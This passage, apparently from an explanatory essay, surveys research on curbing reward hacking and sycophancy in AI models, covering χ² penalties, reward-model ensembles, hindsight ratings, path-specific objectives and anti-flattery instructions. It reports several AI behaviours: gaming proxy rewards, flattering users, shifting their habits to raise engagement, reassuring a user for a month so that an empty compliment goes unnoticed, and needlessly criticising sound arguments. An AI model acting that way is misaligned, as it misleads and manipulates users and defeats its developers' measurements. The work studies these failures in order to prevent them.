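The rule stops training once the proxy's gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its steepest possible rate. That threshold is 50% of the steepest rate if θ is at most 30°, and 87% if θ could be as large as 60°.

Karwowski and colleagues tested the early-stopping rule in small simulated worlds, such as grids that an agent has to cross. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. The rule prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The other four-fifths of experiments had no fall to prevent, so stopping early could only reduce the reward.

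The researchers knew the angle θ because they had constructed both rewards. If a developer underestimates it, the fall may be as large as with no rule at all. The morning assistant's developer can't work out θ from taps and return visits, and would need careful assessments from a sample of users. It might then be simpler to stop training when those assessments peak, much as Shafayat and colleagues did in mathematics with 174 known answers.

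### Penalising distance from the starting policy

RLHF already penalises KL divergence, but that penalty can miss rare, absurd messages. *Correlated Proxies* recommends chi-squared (χ²) divergence instead. χ² divergence depends on how many times more likely an output has become, while KL divergence depends on the logarithm of that ratio.

In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where such messages went from once in 10¹⁸ to once in 100,000, the KL divergence was only 0.0003. The χ² divergence is 100 million. The recommended penalty is

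σ√(1 − r²) × √χ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy and r is its correlation with the true reward, both under the starting policy. In this example the penalty comes to about 8,700 points, against a gain of about 15 in the average score, so the absurd messages no longer pay.

The other recommendation is to penalise changes in the situations a policy reaches, as well as in the choices it makes. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step made choices close to the starting policy's, but the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. The table gives the true reward in that simulation and in a chatbot test, where a larger reward model stood in for the true goal.

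| Training | Diabetes care (thousands) | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL penalty on choices | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² penalty on choices | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| χ² penalty on situations and choices | −47.6 | same as on choices |
| True reward | −43.4 | not tested |

In diabetes care, the penalty on situations achieved about 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward, while the penalties on choices alone achieved none. For the chatbot, χ² was only slightly better than KL. These results use the best penalty strength, which a developer who can't see the true reward would have to guess.

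For a personal assistant, the difference between penalizing daily choices and penalizing situations should matter in longer interactions. The evening forecast made only small changes each day, but they added up to a new habit. A penalty on the daily choices could miss this, while a penalty on situations could catch it if the developer recorded the user's habits as part of the situation. No formula gives the situation penalty exactly, so the developer has to train another network to estimate it.

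Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take a more cautious approach. They train the policy for the worst true reward that still has correlation r with the proxy. If g is the gain in the proxy, the gain in the true reward is at least

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose an update raises the proxy by 1 and has a χ² divergence of 2. With r = 0.9, the true reward is certain to rise by at least 0.46. With r = 0.5, the same update could lower it by 0.37. The method had better worst-case results than the one in *Correlated Proxies* across five simulated environments. It still depends on a good estimate of r, and the formula guarantees nothing about behaviour that the starting policy never shows.

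### Using several reward models

A developer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, hoping that their errors will cancel. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tried this with groups of five models in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). In one kind of group, the models differed only in the random seed for their final training on human preferences. In the other, each model also had its own pretraining, the much longer stage in which a model learns language from general text.

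The researchers used reward model scores to pick the best of several summaries, then used a larger reward model to compare the picks with ordinary output. The picks won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with a group of models that shared pretraining, and 90% with a group of models pretrained separately. Groups also reduced over-optimisation in reinforcement learning, most of all when their models were pretrained separately.

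Combining the scores of several reward models didn't prevent errors that all the models shared. Lists appeared in about 8% of the answers in the preference data, but in about half of those from a model trained on the combined score. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary has fewer chances to be wrong.

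Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate what an extra judge is worth. If the errors of J equally noisy judges have an average correlation of ρ, the group is worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one of their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8.

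They also prove that nobody can find an error shared by all the judges by studying their scores alone. Finding it requires a reference point outside those scores. If every judge gives flattering messages an extra point, the scores are the same as they would be if those messages really were a point better. Disagreement between judges is therefore a poor way to detect a shared error, because the judges all make it.

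In another test, five judges chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. They picked a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the candidates. This was 2.8 percentage points better than single judges, and no more sophisticated way of combining the scores clearly beat a plain average. Afrin and Shihab also devised a way to certify a limit on the error, but they estimated that a useful certificate would require about 100,000 pairs of checked answers, and they had only 80.

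Training against a group of models can end in the same collapse as self-grading. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a group's reward kept rising late in training while accuracy on school mathematics fell. Running several models takes less computation if they share one main network with separate output layers, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes, but sharing also makes their errors more alike. For the morning assistant, five reward models trained on the same users' taps would all learn to score compliments highly.

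### Ratings after the consequences are known

Users normally rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that this encourages over-optimisation, because the rating depends on what the user expects to happen and the assistant's answer shapes that expectation. For example, a shopper who wrongly believes that a television has a certain feature will rate the sales assistant well until she gets the television home and finds the feature missing.

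In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the evaluator sees a plausible outcome before giving a rating. A model generates the outcome, so nobody has to wait for a real one. This method gave better results than ordinary RLHF in tasks about shopping, restaurants and choosing courses, both in simulated experiments and in evaluations by people. The researchers' analysis suggests that hindsight weakens the incentive to mislead even if the outcomes come from the assistant's own model of the world.

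The simulated outcome has to expose the mistake, which is easy when the mistake is a missing feature on a television. But if the assistant wrongly believes that late messages are ruining a user's sleep, it will probably simulate a month in which she mutes her phone and sleeps better. A rating of that simulated month would then confirm the assistant's belief, as a self-validated reward does.

Measuring a real outcome is a better test. For example, the assistant could ask the user to mute her messages after 10 p.m. on nights chosen by coin flip, then compare her sleep on muted and unmuted nights. If her sleep varies by about an hour from night to night, it would take about 16 nights of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-hour effect. A half-hour effect would take about 63 of each, or four months in total. The developer gets much less evidence this way, but it is more reliable.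 The method only works for claims that the user can act on.

Surveys of what users prefer on reflection cost less. Each Sunday, the developer could ask the user which of the week's insights she was glad to get, and train on those answers instead of on taps. This should help when she opens messages on impulse and regrets it. It helps less when she holds a false belief, since participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often considered the flattering chatbot objective. In the simulation by Milli and colleagues, ranking tweets by what people said they wanted reduced anger but also removed views from the other side.

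Waiting longer for the rating can improve the proxy, but it can also reward the assistant for working on the user in the meantime. Suppose users would give these ratings:

| What the assistant does | Rating that day | Rating after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Sends a candid insight | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Sends a compliment | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Sends a compliment, then a month of reassurance | 0.90 | 0.85 |

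Collecting ratings after a month instead of on the same day makes a candid insight score higher than an empty compliment, as long as the assistant chooses only the opening message. If training rewards the assistant for the whole month of messages, its best strategy is to send the compliment and keep the user from finding out that it is empty.

The developer could use the late rating to score only the opening message and have a fixed policy write the rest. That removes the reward for planning a month of reassurance, but a single reassuring message could still earn a good late rating. Karwowski and colleagues likewise found milder Goodhart effects in agents that gave less weight to future rewards, although such agents also miss delayed benefits.

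### Removing the incentive to change the user

A message can raise the reward by being useful, or by changing the user so that she reacts more favourably. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes rewarding only effects that don't come through changing the user. The designer draws a diagram of what causes what and marks some parts as delicate, such as the user's preferences. Training then scores each action as if the delicate parts had developed as they would have under a default policy.

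In the evening forecast, the delicate part is how often the user works. She naturally works on 20% of evenings, and predicting that she will work with probability p raises that rate to 0.2 + 0.6p. A path-specific objective scores every prediction against the natural rate, so the best prediction is 0.2 and the assistant gains nothing by making her more predictable.

However, a prediction of 0.2 still raises her rate to 32%. The objective removes the incentive to change her but not the side effects of ordinary operation. Another drawback is that the forecast is 12 points too low.

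Another approach is to penalise changes in users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, the 2022 study that used random recommendations as a baseline, trains a model on past interactions to predict how a new recommender would shift users' preferences. It then penalises the recommender for shifts outside a range the designer considers safe. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulating users and still generated engagement.

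The evening forecast shows how much the effect of a penalty depends on the baseline. Always predicting 0 and always predicting 1 both have a squared error of 0.20, although they leave the user working on 20% and 80% of evenings. If the score also loses c for each unit of distance from a baseline rate of 20%, any positive c favours always predicting 0, which leaves her behaviour unchanged.

If the developer adds the penalty only after the assistant has raised her rate to 50%, and uses that rate as the baseline, 20% and 80% are equally far from it. Once c is above about 0.17, the best policy is to keep her at 50%, so the penalty preserves the habit that the assistant created.

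To avoid this, the developer needs a baseline that the assistant hasn't influenced. Records from before the user started using the assistant will help for a while, but they become outdated as she changes for unrelated reasons. A comparison group of new users, as in the experiments described earlier, gives a better estimate.

No baseline by itself separates welcome changes from unwelcome ones. The penalty would also hold back the novelist who wants to work more evenings. She could set a target before the assistant starts, and the developer could measure distance from it. This respects a choice the assistant hasn't influenced, but she would need a way to change her mind later.

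### Instructions against agreement

Instructions are much cheaper because they don't require retraining. De la Loza and Madisetti, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, tested them in a study published on 30 September 2026, according to the French technology site Clubic. They ran 1,280 simulated conversations with eight models, using 16 scenarios based on clinical cases of people with delusions. Telling the models not to support a user's statements merely to be agreeable reduced confirmation of delusional beliefs by 73.8%. Also telling them to reread each answer for sycophancy before sending it raised the reduction to 77%.

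The extra check removed only about an eighth of the remaining confirmation, and it adds computation to every reply. No real patients took part.

In *The Silicon Mirror*, Shah (2026) got a similar result with common misconceptions. A simulated user stated each one and pressed the point over three turns. Shah compared no instruction, an instruction to be truthful, and an elaborate system that looked for signs of persuasion, changed the model's instructions, and had a critic send back sycophantic drafts.

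| Model | No instruction | "Be truthful" | Elaborate system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.6% | 2.1% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.0% | 8.5% | 14.2% |

The figures are the share of 437 answers that were sycophantic. On Claude, the elaborate system gave three fewer sycophantic answers than the simple instruction. On Gemini it did worse, probably because Shah had developed its detector on Claude conversations and the detector rarely went off. Each model judged its own answers, although Gemini agreed with Claude's verdicts in 149 of the 150 cases that Shah cross-checked.

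These tests use claims that the model can recognise as false. An instruction to be truthful doesn't help the assistant judge claims it can't check, such as a user's claim that her sister ruins her sleep. A strong instruction may also produce needless criticism, as when notes about a user's past complaints led Claude Opus 4.7 to find flaws in sound arguments.

Results may also differ in the finished product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared ChatGPT's ordinary chat interface with the API, the direct connection for developers that researchers normally use for testing, and found that they behaved very differently over 56 conversations of 20 turns. An instruction that works through the API therefore needs another test in the chat interface.

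### User control over stored claims

Instructions don't correct a false note in memory. The assistant could show the user each stored claim with its date, its source and whether she has confirmed it. She could then tell "You said you sleep badly after late messages" from "I guessed this from one night in March". Unconfirmed guesses could expire after a month, and the assistant could ignore its earlier conclusions when it looks for evidence.

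Letting users review and delete the assistant's notes should help with the errors that Chen and colleagues found, in which agents recorded proposals as confirmed facts even though users had ignored them. But reviewing notes takes effort, and users may confirm a plausible falsehood, as Forer's students did. Deleting a claim also doesn't stop the assistant from inferring it again, and if the developer has trained on the old conversations, the deletion doesn't undo the change to the weights.

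### Rules set by providers

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should behave. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not flatter users or always agree with them. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on people who treat the assistant as a companion. Under that section, the assistant should support these users' ties to the wider world and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance.

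Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude rules out sycophancy and flattery, and says that Claude should not actively optimise for engagement or reliance. It says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people see again because the friendship is good for them and not out of compulsion. It allows reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who wants working code but doesn't want to learn programming might endorse relying on Claude to write it.

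A reviewer can check a transcript for the behaviour described in OpenAI's companion section, such as discouraging someone from seeing friends. Anthropic's test for reliance is closer to the true goal but harder to check, because the transcript doesn't record what the user would think on reflection.

There is little evidence of compliance, and some of it comes from the companies themselves. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 complied with its rules in 97% of difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the rules and ran the test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* provides some independent support. It found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o in the chat interface and reinforced delusions less, but it didn't measure compliance with the Model Spec. The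 violation rates that Huang and colleagues measured are evidence against compliance, though the test messages were chosen to provoke violations.

Both documents mainly govern what a model does in conversation. A company could train a model to follow every rule in them and still release whichever version brought the most users back. The daily active user target reported by the New York Times dates from the same months as OpenAI's section on reliance. Outsiders would need to see the criteria for each launch to know whether such a target affected which model was released.

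### Protecting the morning insight

The developer of the morning assistant would have to combine several remedies, because each leaves at least one of the three drifts largely untouched:

| Remedy | Drift that remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping or a distance penalty | Confirmation of its own conclusions | Saved notes can turn guesses into facts without any training |
| Several reward models | Approval | They all learn from users who tap "agree" on compliments |
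| Ratings after a month | Engagement | Return visits may still decide which version the developer keeps |
| Path-specific objective or shift penalty | Approval | A compliment that fits what the user already believes doesn't need to change her |
| Instruction against agreement | Confirmation of its own conclusions | The assistant is agreeing with its notes, not with the user |
| Sources and dates on stored claims | Engagement | A true, well-sourced insight can still end with a teaser |

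Other safeguards have similar gaps. Shapira and colleagues' correction for agreement needs a list of false beliefs. In Williams and colleagues' simulation, a judge used to filter conversations still let harmful ones through.

The developer could easily start by telling the assistant not to agree merely to please, labeling every stored guess, and no longer using return visits to choose between versions. For a claim that might change how the user lives, the developer could add the coin-flip test. The user would then get fewer insights, and on some mornings none. Users would probably also open fewer messages, and someone at the company would have to accept that lower figure.
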